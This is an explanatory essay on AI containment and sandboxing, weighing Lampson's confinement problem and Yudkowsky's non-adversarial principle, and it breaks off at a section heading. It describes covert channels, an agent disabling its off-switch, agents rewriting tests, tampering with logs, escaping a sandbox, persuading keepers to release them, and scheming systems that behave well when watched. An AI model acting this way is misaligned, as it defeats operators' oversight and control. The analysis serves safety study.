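# Is AI containment a viable strategy, or a sign that development has already failed?

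## What containment is and how it differs from alignment

AI containment means running an artificial intelligence system behind barriers that limit what it can reach, learn and send out, whatever the system is trying to do. It is also called "boxing" or "confinement", and *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) treats the three terms as synonyms. The idea developed around artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that would match or exceed people across most intellectual tasks. Companies also use containment today when they train and test AI systems in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments with restricted access to everything outside.

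People who worry about advanced AI disagree about what the need for containment shows. One view is close to AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's non-adversarial principle, a design rule that operators and an advanced AI should never come into conflict. On this view, developers who need containment have built a system they cannot trust, and because such a system is very hard to repair, the project has already failed. The opposing view is that containment is a sensible precaution but not a solution.

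### Lampson's confinement problem

The problem of containment arose in computer security before it arose in AI. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, the computer scientist Butler Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who gives private data to a program owned by someone else, such as one that calculates the customer's tax. Lampson assumed that designers already knew how to stop the program from reading or changing files the customer had not opened to it. The program could still do the job badly, but then the customer would have the wrong answers as evidence. It could also pass the data to its owner, generally without leaving any sign. The confinement problem is how to prevent that leak.

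Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious, such as writing the data to a file that the owner can open later, but others are not. The owner has to see a bill, so the program could encode data in the amount it charges. Restricting the form of the bill cuts this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but cutting it to zero takes more drastic measures. A program could also vary how hard it works the machine, in a pattern that a second program detects from changes in the computer's speed. That signal is noisy, but a suitable code gets a message through as long as the effect is not zero. Lampson called paths like this one covert channels, because nobody intended them to carry information, as distinct from storage and from legitimate channels such as the bill.

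Forbidding a program to call any other program would be enough to confine it. Lampson rejected this rule as "quite impractical", since the operating system is itself a program and even reading from disk involves a call to it. He proposed instead that a confined program may call another only if the customer trusts that other program or confines it too. The customer also decides in advance everything that goes into the bill and the covert channels. The operating system enforces this by slowing the program down or generating spurious disk traffic until its effect on the machine matches what the customer specified. This may be very inefficient, and a customer who can accept some leakage may prefer to limit it.

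Two remarks in Lampson's note are important for AI. The first is that confinement is a constraint someone imposes when a program runs, "not an intrinsic property of a program." The same tax program can run confined on one machine and unconfined on another, and the fact that a customer confined it doesn't show whether it would have leaked data. The second is his distinction between a trusted program, which the customer believes will not leak, and a trustworthy one, which actually guards against every leak.

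### The move to AI

The idea had reached AI by 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) credited the nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler with proposing that people could hold superhuman machines inside "rules or physical confinement" and use their results safely. Vinge thought neither would work, but he distinguished physical confinement, such as a locked house with a thin data line to the outside, from rules such as Asimov's Laws, which Isaac Asimov's fiction builds into the minds of robots. Today only confinement is called containment, and rules built into a machine's mind are part of alignment.

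The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's *Leakproofing the singularity* (2012), a response to the philosopher David Chalmers, defined an "Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem" and proposed a protocol for a more secure container. Yampolskiy claimed only that the protocol might delay harm from superintelligence while people got some benefit from the machine. A related proposal is the Oracle AI, a confined system that can only answer questions. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* rates it strictly safer than an AI that is free to act, but still not very safe, because the people who ask the questions can still be manipulated.

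Lampson's program served an owner outside the container, who collected the data it leaked. An AI system might have aims of its own, so its container has to stop it from acting as well as from leaking data, and it might escape through the person who reads its output. The entry on AI boxing at LessWrong, an online forum with a long-running discussion of AI risk, names two difficulties: keeping the system from interacting with the world, and keeping it from persuading its keeper to release it.

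### Three limits on a coding agent

Suppose an online shop's checkout page charges some customers twice. An engineer asks an AI agent to fix the bug. The agent is a language model that uses tools to read files and run commands, and it chooses each step based on the results of the last. It works in a sandbox that holds a copy of the shop's code and some tests.

Containment limits what the agent can act on, what it can learn, and what can leave the sandbox. The agent can edit the copy but not the live shop, and its commands cannot reach other machines. The sandbox holds no customer records or passwords, and perhaps also leaves out the final tests that will decide whether the repair counts. When the agent finishes, only a patch (a list of proposed changes to the code) leaves the sandbox, and the engineer reads it before it is applied to the live shop. The patch is the counterpart of Lampson's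 bill. Somebody has to receive it for the agent's work to be useful, and it carries far more than tens of bits, which is why people argue over how capable a system a container can hold while still letting useful work out.

Current definitions of sandboxing are similar. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) calls for a restricted view of the file system, bounded network access and no credentials unless someone explicitly grants them. It warns that protection is no longer complete once a component of the agent finds an unfiltered channel or a helper tool outside the sandbox. Engineers isolate agents in different ways. Some sandboxes share the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the machine they protect, and others rely on the managed runtime of a programming language. *SideKernel* (2026) presents a sandbox that gives the agent its own small virtual machine, in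 effect a simulated computer. In *Airlock*, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) propose routing all network and storage traffic through a second virtual machine beside the agent's, so that the rules still hold if the agent takes over the machine it runs on.

Physically disconnecting a system from the internet, known as an air gap, is only part of containment. Babcock and colleagues point out that an air gap does not protect the integrity of the tests, the monitoring systems or the hardware. A coding agent with no network access could still rewrite the tests in its sandbox or delete the record of what it had done.

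Sandboxes are also useful for agents that their developers fully trust. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs each task in its own cloud sandbox with a snapshot of the files, network restrictions and a quota of computing resources. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that such sandboxes keep one run from contaminating another and let engineers reproduce, diagnose and roll back failures.

### Containment, alignment, monitoring and shutdown

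Suppose the agent, while looking for the cause of the double charges, could make the error disappear by deleting the table of orders in the live database. Containment prevents the loss if the sandbox has no route to the database, so that the agent issues the command but it fails. Alignment prevents the loss if the agent never issues the command because its own aims and dispositions fit what its developers intend. (Alignment also refers to the work of producing that fit.) Monitoring means that a log, an engineer or a second model follows the agent's commands and raises an alarm, but the alarm alone doesn't stop anything. Shutdown means halting the agent, which helps only if someone decides to do it in time and no copy is running elsewhere.

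The 2023 forum post *Separating the “control problem” from the “alignment problem”* distinguishes the two by whether they change an agent's policy, meaning the way it selects actions. Alignment changes the policy, while monitoring, capability limits, kill switches and controlled environments leave it as it was. The post treats alignment and control as independent, and its two-by-two table shows that all four combinations are plausible. In one, a misaligned AGI has a monitor and a kill switch, and the post says humanity should probably just use the switch. In another, an aligned AGI has no such tools, and people might flourish while worrying about a rare but serious mistake. If a contained agent does no harm, that alone doesn't show whether it was aligned or the containment worked.

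The post groups containment, monitoring and shutdown together as "control", and in practice they depend on one another. Babcock and colleagues discuss the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion of tripwires that monitor an AGI and shut it down if it seems to be behaving dangerously. An AGI with full command of its own hardware could remove the tripwires, but barriers inside the container could keep it from disabling them, or even from learning what they are. According to Abdollahi and colleagues, audits that followed recent incidents found that some present-day agents had already disabled monitoring and tampered with logs.

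Conflating these terms still does harm. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that even writers who discuss "loss of control" at length do not first define control, and that the literature often describes its loss as closely related to misalignment. Someone who hears that a laboratory "lost control" of an agent cannot tell whether the containment failed, the agent had the wrong aims, or nobody was monitoring it.

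### The stages of development

The details vary by developer, but a current model usually goes through four stages, and it could encounter the double-charging bug at any of them.

In training by reinforcement learning, software sets the model a task, scores the attempt, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the task is to fix a bug, the model works in a throwaway sandbox and hidden tests score its patch. Nobody needs the patch afterwards, so the barriers can be tight. Next, the developer or an outside body tests what the model can do, including dangerous things such as breaking into computer systems. Access stays narrow, though a realistic test may need some connection to the outside. The company's own staff then start using the model to fix real bugs, so it needs the actual code and perhaps some passwords, and its patches go into software the company uses.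 After public release, strangers use the model, often on machines the developer does not run, and many of the barriers depend on what the user sets up.

*SideKernel* reports, on anecdotal evidence, that most users of AI coding agents run them without a sandbox, although the security field recommends sandboxing any untrusted component.

Developers loosen barriers during development chiefly because the barriers obstruct their work. *Agentic AI Security* (2025) notes that sandboxing can add overhead and make a system less efficient. An agent that cannot download a library will also struggle to repair code that depends on it. Babcock and colleagues, who sort containers into light, medium and heavy, worried that a container might be usable only up to a point, after which a researcher would break something security-critical to get round a limitation. Developers may also loosen a barrier because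 each stage should yield evidence about the model, and with good evidence they need the barrier less. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a barrier was loosened because the tests went well or because the developer had a deadline.

The stage does not determine how strict the containment is either. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has permission modes that *Externalization in LLM Agents* describes as ranging from fully autonomous work to human approval of every tool call. The same model can be heavily restricted in one window and barely restricted in the next, much like Lampson's program on its two machines.

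### Trustworthy and unverified

A trustworthy system is one that would not cause serious harm even if the barriers around it came down. A trustworthy coding agent with access to the live database, the passwords and an open network would fix the checkout and stop. Trustworthiness differs slightly from alignment because it depends on a system's abilities and surroundings as well as its dispositions. A well-aligned agent may still do damage if somebody hides hostile instructions in a file it reads (an attack called prompt injection), or if it invents the name of a software package and an attacker has put malware under that name. A badly aligned system may be harmless because it is not capable of much.

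An unverified system is one that nobody has yet shown to be trustworthy, whether or not it would behave well. For example, a company might run two coding agents in identical sandboxes, only one of which would sell the customer records if it got the chance. Before anyone has tested them, both are unverified, and a careful company treats them alike.

Much of the dispute over containment comes from confusing "unverified" with "untrustworthy". "We cannot trust this system" may mean that we lack grounds for trust, or that the system would do harm. The need for a box directly establishes only the first. The argument that a boxed AI is already a failed AI starts there, but it relies on the second meaning when it claims that such systems are very hard to repair, since a system that was fine all along needs no repair. Security jargon makes the two meanings easier to confuse. When *SideKernel* calls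 AI agents "untrusted system components", it applies a default that covers any program of unknown quality and does not imply that the agents are harmful. Defenders of boxing can make the opposite mistake and treat an unverified system as probably fine, which the word does not support either.

Babcock and colleagues distinguish containment from alignment. They write that an AGI would need no container if it had correctly learned human values and would help its creators find and fix its bugs, or at least not resist them. They add that experience with software suggests developers are very unlikely to get this right on the first try. On this account, containment is for the period when nobody knows whether developers have succeeded.

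Two kinds of untrustworthy behavior recur in the debate, and they look different to someone observing the sandbox. Scheming is hiding misaligned aims from developers to pursue them later. Score-seeking is pursuing a high grade on the current task regardless of instructions or side effects, without a long-term hidden plan. Given the double-charging bug, a score-seeking agent might rewrite the tests so that they pass, and an engineer who reads the patch carefully has a fair chance of noticing. A scheming agent would fix the checkout properly because people are watching the sandbox.

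## The argument that needing containment means development has failed

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued since 2001 that developers who have to watch a sandbox for signs of scheming made their important mistake earlier, when they built something that needed watching. The case against containment draws heavily on his texts, but they don't fully support the slogan "a boxed AI is a failed AI", because he also tells developers in them to use an air gap.

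### The adversarial attitude

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) sets out a design for "Friendly" AI, meaning AI that benefits people and does not harm them, even after it has become far more capable than they are. Yudkowsky thought that stories of resentful djinns who grant wishes to the letter, and films about machines that rebel, had misled people into treating an AI like a servant they expect to betray them and piling safeguard on safeguard. He called this the adversarial attitude, and objected that such safeguards begin to matter only long after the AI has started to go wrong: "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost."

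The claim that needing containment means you have "already lost" depends on an assumption about the AI's power. Yudkowsky asked designers to assume that nobody can forcibly constrain an AI, and he called this conservative in the engineer's sense. A cautious revenue forecast for a toll bridge assumes half the expected traffic, but a cautious structural design assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. For AI, the equivalent of that heavy load is a system that improves itself to superintelligence within weeks or hours, before anyone can shut it down. Yudkowsky also thought this rapid rise was the most likely course of events. He wrote that a solution relying on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs might work for a while but would fail utterly in the long term. Someone who expects slower progress can still design under his assumption without believing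 that the first lapse is final.

The attitude causes problems even while the AI is weak. If an AI can revise its own code and programmers force a feature on it that conflicts with its other goals, they need an inhibition to protect the feature, another to protect that inhibition, and more to interrupt the AI whenever its thinking becomes too sophisticated. Yudkowsky called this situation, in which every gain in ability becomes a danger, the Adversarial Swamp. He was describing restraints inside the AI's mind, but people who build containers have a similar problem, since they must strengthen the container each time the system inside becomes more capable.

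His alternative was "unity of will", in which the AI reaches the decisions that an idealised altruistic human would reach, including decisions about safeguards on itself. Yudkowsky expected young AIs to be less trustworthy than humans, because they would be new and untried, and he called the need for safeguards a fact. A Friendly AI would recommend precautions for another untested AI, so it should accept them for itself. If there is a significant chance that an AI is unFriendly, it is worth having a safeguard that hampers a Friendly AI slightly and an unFriendly one greatly. One of his examples is a recorder that writes a readable version of the AI's thinking to storage that the AI cannot tamper with. (A scheming AI would also claim to welcome the recorder, so an AI's consent is weak evidence that it deserves trust.)

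Some of the safeguards he proposed were mechanical. He suggested that any self-improving system should carry a counter of its own improvements. If it normally makes 1,000 a day, it should stop improving itself and call the programmers when it reaches 50,000 without their approval. At 51,000 it should save its state and shut down. For AIs of intermediate maturity, he added an emergency shutdown at 51,050 that would work whether or not the AI's own goals supported it. He allowed this only if a later version of the AI that discovered the device could agree that the earlier one had been fallible enough to need it. He called the counter makeshift and hoped a well-run project would never come near the first limit.

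### A rule against conflict

By January 2017 Yudkowsky had turned the complaint into a rule against conflict between an AI and its developers, set out in *Non-adversarial principle*, an article on the reference website Arbital. Under this rule, developers who give an AI an off-switch should first ask how to make an AI that wants the switch to exist, and only later how to guard it. If they think the AI is not ready for the internet, they should first ask how to build one that would not try to do anything there even with access.

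In the companion page *Niceness is the first line of defense*, Yudkowsky told designers to begin as if boxing and similar measures did not exist, so that they concentrate on an AI that will not want to hurt anyone, however much power it has. Boxing is then a backstop. In another companion page, *The AI must tolerate your safety measures*, he asked developers to check whether each safety measure would set the AI against them. A developer who wants a box should think first about an agent that cares only about things inside the box, rather than about twelve layers of Faraday cages (metal enclosures that block radio signals) and fifteen metres of concrete.

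He was wary of going further and building an agent that actively wants to stay inside, because it might build a superintelligence outside the box to make sure it never left. The more modest target is an agent with no incentive to interfere. That isn't enough for self-modifying systems, because an AI that is indifferent to a piece of safety code would tend to leave it out when it rewrites itself.

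The rule rests on the fact that everything that happens inside an AI, down to each memory access, follows from what its developers built. This is true even if the AI rewrites its own code, since the original code led to the new code. So if part of the AI searches for ways to outwit its operators, the developers set that search going. They had no reason to, because the search would hurt them if it succeeded and waste computing power if it failed. When such a search starts, Arbital concludes, "the design and methodology has already failed."

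The argument's weak point is Arbital's claim that everything inside the computer is "our fault and our choice". Developers can cause something without choosing or foreseeing it. A programmer who writes a goal into an AI line by line has some chance of spotting a harmful search before running it, but a developer who trains a model by rewarding high scores doesn't write its behaviour directly and may learn of the search only when it turns up in a log. The argument does establish that knowingly running a search for ways to hurt you is foolish if you can avoid it, but developers still need ways to detect and avoid such searches.

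Yudkowsky treats an AI as a process that searches for a strategy that achieves a goal, and he separately argues that a box is a poor answer once that search is running. An air gap doesn't stop the AI from searching for ways onto the internet, and can only try to ensure that it finds none. To rely on that, the people who built the air gap must have ruled out every strategy the AI might consider, including those no human has thought of. Arbital's examples are an AI that produces mobile-phone signals by modulating its memory accesses, much like one of Lampson's covert channels, and an AI that talks its operators into releasing it. Neither would now be a surprise, because people have written them down, so the worry is about strategies nobody has described. Even if the builders had blocked everything, it would be hard for them to be confident of it.

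Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* distinguishes three approaches to controlling an AI. Directing an AI means getting it to want the right thing in some area, so nobody minds if its searches succeed. Limiting it means getting it not to think or act at all in areas where its developers have not aligned it. For example, a limited AI that is given an internet feed leaves it alone. Opposing it means trying to stop it from succeeding at the wrong thing, on the assumption that it would do the wrong thing if it could. Arbital classes air gaps and Faraday cages as opposition, but many people who set up a sandbox don't make that assumption. An engineer who sandboxes a coding agent to keep one run from contaminating the next assumes nothing about what the agent would do outside.

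### The reactor's containment shell

Yudkowsky mainly compares AI containment to the concrete shell around a nuclear reactor. The shell is there in case the core melts down, but designers don't let a meltdown happen on the grounds that the shell will hold. He argues that AI developers should likewise pretend the air gap doesn't exist, or that the AI will get internet access anyway, and design a system that would still be safe. Arbital also has a stricter version, the omnipotence test, which a design fails if the AI would cause a disaster once it was all-powerful and all-knowing.

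However strong the design seems, Arbital says, people would probably still be "wise to airgap an AI under development". But Yudkowsky rejects any plan that relies on the air gap. He says that if the AI tries to escape, its operators should be astonished and look for the assumption that failed, even if the air gap held. He warns against taking comfort in a blocked escape and concluding that the box worked and development can continue. He adds that many safety measures come into play only after something else has gone wrong, which implies that other things may already have gone wrong without anyone noticing.

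Engineers put containment shells around reactors they believe to be sound, and nobody takes the shell as evidence that they built the core badly. This counts against the view that containing an AI proves its development has failed. "Needing containment" can mean that prudent people would not run the system without a barrier, which is true of good reactors, or that the plan fails if the barrier does. Yudkowsky objects to the second kind of plan, and you can't tell from a sandbox alone which kind its owner has.

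In another respect, the comparison makes AI containment look more reliable than it should. Engineers can calculate the heat and pressure a reactor shell has to withstand, and a melting core does not search for the thinnest part of the concrete. If an AI searches for a way out, the strength its container needs depends on how well it searches, and that may be what its developers understand least. Reactor shells are therefore a good model for the role of containment in a plan, but a poor guide to how much a container can withstand.

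### The argument in four premises

To get from these texts to the claim that containment is not a viable strategy, one needs something like this:

1. A system needs containment only if its developers cannot trust it outside.
2. Development aims at a trustworthy system, so needing containment shows that development has missed its aim.
3. An untrustworthy system in a box gives little lasting benefit.
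4. It is very hard to turn an untrustworthy system into a trustworthy one.

Therefore containment is not a viable strategy.

Premise 1 is nearly true by definition if "cannot trust" means only that the system is unverified, but much harder to establish if the phrase means that the system is untrustworthy.

Premise 2 combines a claim about what developers want with a claim about timing, and each is open to objection. A company that sells a coding agent for use only in sandboxes may never have aimed to make one that would be safe with the live database and the passwords. Lampson's customer likewise needed only a tax program that could not leak, not a trustworthy one. Yudkowsky had an answer to this in 2001. He conceded that the commercial AI of the day was no threat to humanity, but argued that commercial systems were getting smarter and that it would be hard to add the right structure to a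 system built without it. He therefore advised companies whose projects might eventually pass the human level to put each structural feature of Friendliness in place one stage before they needed it. This is a good answer for a company that builds each model on the last and gives each more freedom, but a weaker one for someone who makes a narrow tool and intends to keep it narrow.

The timing claim is weaker. Containing a system during training shows only that the developer has not yet reached the aim, not that development has failed. Premise 2 becomes convincing when the developer thinks the work is done, or has released the system, and still cannot remove the barriers.

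Yudkowsky has defended premise 3 the longest. In 2001 he wrote that an unFriendly AI more intelligent than humans would probably be a "total loss for humanity" even in a locked basement with no internet access and a single text terminal. Arbital's *Boxed AI* says the central difficulty is finding a channel that the AI cannot use to manipulate people but that carries information important enough to change large events. A boxed system might safely report that certain theorems, chosen in advance, have proofs in standard set theory, but nobody knows how to save the world with that information. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues that computers under a dozen metres of concrete are safe but useless. It adds that if the AI may talk to one person, Alice, and she carries out steps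 she doesn't understand in order to build what it designs, then the AI is acting on the world through her. Yudkowsky and Soares now find the debate rather quaint, since AI companies are doing all they can to connect their systems to the internet.

These arguments are about superintelligence and world-changing results. A coding agent that repairs a checkout page for an engineer who can read the patch provides a real benefit through a narrow channel, so premise 3 needs to be restricted to systems whose output people cannot check.

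Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a discussion among five people, has the clearest statement of premise 4. Open Philanthropy is a grant-making organisation, and MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works. Yudkowsky did not know of any technique that would turn a powerful system "built of arbitrary stuff" into a Friendly one. He allowed that one might be possible but was not counting on it. He said a project that designs for Friendliness from the start ends up with many places where it can use whatever methods it likes, but he was "much gloomier" about building freely and adding Friendliness afterwards. He thought individual pieces of a freely built system might be reusable, but probably not the whole architecture.

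Two others in the conversation disagreed. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, described a sliding scale on which more technical safety work lets developers add safety later. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, doubted that an AI would be dangerous merely because it contained perceptual modules that nobody understood in detail. Yudkowsky was also fairly relaxed about such modules. He worried about the parts of a system that choose actions, especially those that choose changes to the system itself. The conversation records what informed people expected in 2013, but it is not evidence of how hard repair has been since.

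Even if we grant all four premises, the conclusion does not quite follow. A developer might contain a system in order to use it, which has little value according to premise 3, or to repair it, which will probably fail according to premise 4. But a developer might also contain a system to find out whether it is trustworthy, or to prevent damage until somebody deletes it, and neither premise counts against these uses. The argument supports the narrower conclusion that developers should not plan to get lasting value out of an untrustworthy system by keeping it in a box. This is close to what Yudkowsky himself says, and it is compatible with putting every new system behind an air gap.

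### Three meanings of "failed"

People who say development has failed may mean that the design is wrong, that nobody can rescue the project, or that the work is unfinished, and each of these claims needs different premises.

Suppose engineers discover that the agent they asked to fix the double-charging bug also looked for a route from the sandbox to the live database, and found none. In Yudkowsky's sense the design has failed, even though the sandbox held. This claim relies on premise 2 and the strong form of premise 1, that the system would do harm if it could. It does not require premise 3 or 4, because a developer can abandon a bad design and start again with a better one. The evidence for the claim is the agent's attempt to reach the database. The engineers would have had reason to sandbox the agent even if it had made no such attempt.

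Showing that the project is beyond rescue requires the strong form of premise 1, the other three premises, and an assumption missing from the list, because the four premises leave the developer free to delete the system and build another. In Yudkowsky's 2001 picture, the missing assumption is a very fast rise to superintelligence, which leaves no room for even one unrecoverable error before that point. A wrong design means a lost project if the first seriously untrustworthy system is also the last one people get to build, but not if the system is a coding agent that its developer can switch off and retrain from an earlier version.

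The claim that the work is unfinished requires only the weak form of premise 1, that the developers lack grounds for trusting the system, and the first half of premise 2, that they were aiming for a trustworthy one. Arbital similarly describes an area where an AI is not yet aligned as one where "we didn't finish the alignment here". Every new system is unfinished for a time, including those that turn out well, so calling it "failed" is misleading.

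Anyone who concludes from the need for containment alone that a project has failed still has to show two things. The first is that the design is wrong, and not just that the work is unfinished, which requires evidence about how the system behaves. The second is that the project is beyond rescue, which requires premises 3 and 4 and the assumption that there are no second attempts.

### Why nobody knows how to follow the rule

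Arbital calls implementing the non-adversarial principle "a major open problem". The difficulty is that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to avoid being shut down, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off.

Suppose an agent cares only whether the coffee arrives. It succeeds 99% of the time if nobody interferes, but there is a 5% chance that somebody will press its off-switch on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, the coffee arrives about 94% of the time (0.95 × 0.99). If it disables the switch first, and the detour lowers its success rate by one percentage point, the coffee arrives 98% of the time. The agent disables the switch because more coffee arrives that way, not because it fears death or resents its owners. The same reasoning applies to an agent that wants to fix a checkout page or cure a disease. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, which means that agents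 with very different goals have reasons to take the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on.

The obvious fixes tend to replace one problem with another. If developers make the agent value having an off-switch, it keeps the switch but tries to make sure that nobody presses it. If they make it want the switch pressed whenever its operators want that, it has a reason to influence what the operators want. An agent that values shutting down after a press can still build a second agent to fetch the coffee. Developers could instead try to build an agent that never thinks about the switch, but a general search for accurate beliefs about the world is likely to find it. Arbital links this pattern to what it calls the nearest unblocked strategy, in which the search responds to a blocked course of action by settling on the closest one still open.

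A sandbox can be an obstacle to a goal just as an off-switch can. An agent that can't download a software library it needs to finish its repair has a reason to look for a way round the network restrictions. It needs no long-term plan for this, so the argument applies to score-seeking agents as well as scheming ones. The coffee example describes an idealised agent that pursues one goal without limit, and trained models may not be like that, so experiments are needed to find out how often present-day models act on such reasons.

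If the argument is right, however, a developer's need for containment does not show that the project went wrong. Nobody has a reliable method for building a capable, goal-directed system that lacks these incentives, so careful and careless developers alike will need barriers. Applied strictly, the principle would mean that no such project should go ahead yet. Arbital similarly advises developers not to run an AI's computation in any area where they have not finished aligning it. Developers who follow this advice need a container only in case they are mistaken. Those who run the system anyway, perhaps because they can't finish aligning it without studying it, depend on the container until they finish.

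## Whether needing containment shows that a system is untrustworthy

Developers contain some systems because they know they are dangerous, and others because they do not yet know whether they are. People who argue that a contained AI is a failed AI treat containment as evidence that something is wrong with the system. That evidence is weaker the more often careful people contain things that turn out to be fine.

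### Aircraft, viruses, bank staff and prisoners

Regulators restrict new aircraft without implying that they are badly designed. In the US Code of Federal Regulations, *Flight test areas* allows flight tests only over open water or sparsely populated areas with light air traffic. The rule applies to good and bad prototypes alike, so a plane's confinement to these areas is not evidence of its quality. Another section, *Aircraft having experimental certificates*, also confines an experimental aircraft to an assigned area "until it is shown" that the pilot can control it at all its normal speeds and that it has no hazardous features. The owner therefore knows in advance what evidence will lift the restriction. According to the Experimental Aircraft Association's page *Densely Populated Areas*, most homebuilt planes may fly over such areas after the initial test period.

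Laboratories treat unfamiliar viruses in a similar way. They work at one of four biosafety levels, and in May 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) put specimens that might contain SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, at level 3. *Biosafety Considerations for Research Involving SARS-CoV-2*, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), gives the reasons as the outbreak, the data available at the time and the virus's "unknown properties". Years later a working group from several agencies reviewed the population's immunity, the available medical countermeasures and what scientists had learned about the virus. The CDC then withdrew the level 3 guidance, and its *Laboratory Biosafety Guidelines for working with SARS-CoV-2* (2024) recommends level 2 as the minimum. The change reflected both better knowledge of the virus and the public's greater protection against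 it.

Further study does not always lead to a lower containment level. Under the rules in Florida State University's *BSL-4*, laboratories handle viruses that closely resemble level 4 agents at level 4 until they have enough data, and may then continue at that level or a lower one. Marburg virus belongs at level 4 because people know what it does. A laboratory that has kept it there for thirty years hasn't failed, since nobody was trying to make it safe to release. AI developers usually do want to release the systems they contain, so they can't defend prolonged containment in the same way.

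A bank doesn't give a new employee the vault code, partly because the employee has no track record, but it restricts employees with long records too. The FDIC, which insures US bank deposits, recommends arranging duties so that no one person dominates any transaction. Its *Risk Management Manual of Examination Policies* (2004) explains that when two people take part, one person's work checks the accuracy of the other's, and fraud becomes much less likely. The arrangement also catches honest people's mistakes. It has no end date, and nobody takes it as a sign that the bank has failed to hire honest staff. The bank can protect its money without employees who would be safe alone with all of it.

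Prisoners are the best example for the view that needing containment shows a system is untrustworthy. Serving a sentence is good evidence that someone did something wrong, but only because courts hear evidence before imprisoning people and leave most people free. If a town locked up all its residents, you would learn nothing about a person by finding them in a cell. Even real prisons hold people awaiting trial, whose guilt nobody has established. Courts also have to justify imprisonment because it harms the prisoner. Containment would harm AI systems too if they were moral patients, meaning beings whose interests matter for their own sake. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, thinks they might well be, and says that the methods he discusses for controlling them would then raise "serious and disturbing moral questions".

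Sandboxing is stronger evidence that a model is untrustworthy if its developer sandboxes only models that have misbehaved than if it sandboxes every new model. Suppose that 5% of models are untrustworthy and that developers sandbox all of those. If they also sandbox 90% of the trustworthy ones, the chance that a sandboxed model is untrustworthy is about 5.5%. If they sandbox only 10% of the trustworthy ones, the chance is about 34%. Since developers routinely train and test models in sandboxes, the first figure is closer to the truth for a model in development.

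### How likely harm has to be before a container pays

The numbers in this example are made up. Suppose using a container loses 10 units of value, counting both the engineering and the work it slows down. An untrustworthy system would cause an expected harm (the average over everything it might do) of 1,000 units if uncontained, and the container prevents 80% of that. If *p* is the chance that the system is untrustworthy, the container saves 800 × *p* units on average. It is worth using when 800 × *p* is more than 10, or when *p* is above 1.25%.

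A developer who is 98% sure that a system is trustworthy should therefore still pay for containment. An outsider who learns of this can infer only that the developer thinks the chance that the system is untrustworthy is above 1.25%.

A container is worth using when the chance that the system would otherwise cause harm is greater than the container's cost divided by the harm it would prevent. Suppose a container costs 10 units and would prevent 80% of a 1,000-unit harm. The threshold is then 1.25%. If the possible harm were 100,000 units, the threshold would fall to 0.0125%, or one chance in 8,000, so a developer could be nearly certain that the system is safe and still have reason to contain it. If the container instead cost 400 units because it stopped most useful work, the threshold would be 50%, and a developer who still used it would be showing little trust in the system. If the system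 were so capable that the 10-unit container prevented only 10% of the original 1,000-unit harm, the threshold would be 10%.

Whether a system needs containment depends on how likely it is to cause damage, how much damage it could do, and how easily someone can limit that damage. Two systems that are equally likely to be untrustworthy can therefore differ in whether they need containment, and the more capable one usually needs it more.

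### What an escape attempt adds

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a system is untrustworthy, and its developers watch it in a container. Suppose also that untrustworthy systems try to escape during testing 60% of the time, while trustworthy systems try 2% of the time because they misunderstand the task or the rules.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 contained systems are untrustworthy, and that in a test 30 of those 50 try to get out, as do 19 of the 950 trustworthy ones. Untrustworthy systems then make 30 of the 49 attempts, so an attempt raises the chance that a system is untrustworthy from 5% to about 61%. Of the 951 systems that don't try to get out, 20 are untrustworthy, so not trying lowers the chance to about 2.1%.

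| | Chance the system is untrustworthy | Expected harm without the container | Expected harm with it, plus its cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 5% | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| After a test with no attempt | 2.1% | 21 | 14 | 7 |
| After an attempt | 61% | 612 | 132 | 480 |

Containment is still worthwhile after a test in which a system makes no attempt to escape, though the benefit is much smaller. The need for containment is therefore weak evidence that development has failed, since even the systems that pass such a test need it, and 98% of them are trustworthy. An escape attempt is strong evidence, because untrustworthy systems make one thirty times as often as trustworthy ones.

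After an attempt, the container saves 480 units, but about 122 units of expected harm remain, not counting the cost of the container. That is more than twice the 50 units the developers would have risked by running the system untested with no container. Developers who carry on because the container blocked the attempt are therefore taking a bigger risk than the one they refused at the start.

The 61% depends heavily on the assumption that trustworthy systems rarely try to get around their containment. A coding agent might bypass a network restriction to download a library it needs, then finish the repair and stop. By the definition used here the agent is trustworthy, since it would cause no serious harm without the barriers, but it still made an attempt. If 20% of trustworthy systems did things like this, an attempt would raise the chance that a system is untrustworthy only to about 14%.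 Developers can better judge what an attempt means by looking at what the system tried to reach and what it knew about the rules.

A system that breaks through boundaries to finish its task can cause serious harm without malice, and a developer who wants to remove the boundaries needs to know about that harm. *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority*, an opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine, concludes too quickly that neither of the 2026 incidents is evidence that frontier AI cannot be trusted, on the grounds that neither involved malice. By its account, Anthropic's models mistook real systems for part of an exercise, while OpenAI's model appears to have recognised a boundary and treated it as an obstacle.

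The 60% is also open to question, because a scheming system behaves well when it thinks people are watching. If only 5% of untrustworthy systems tried to get out during tests, a test with no escape attempt would lower the chance that a system is untrustworthy from 5% to just 4.9%.

### Whether this concedes the original point

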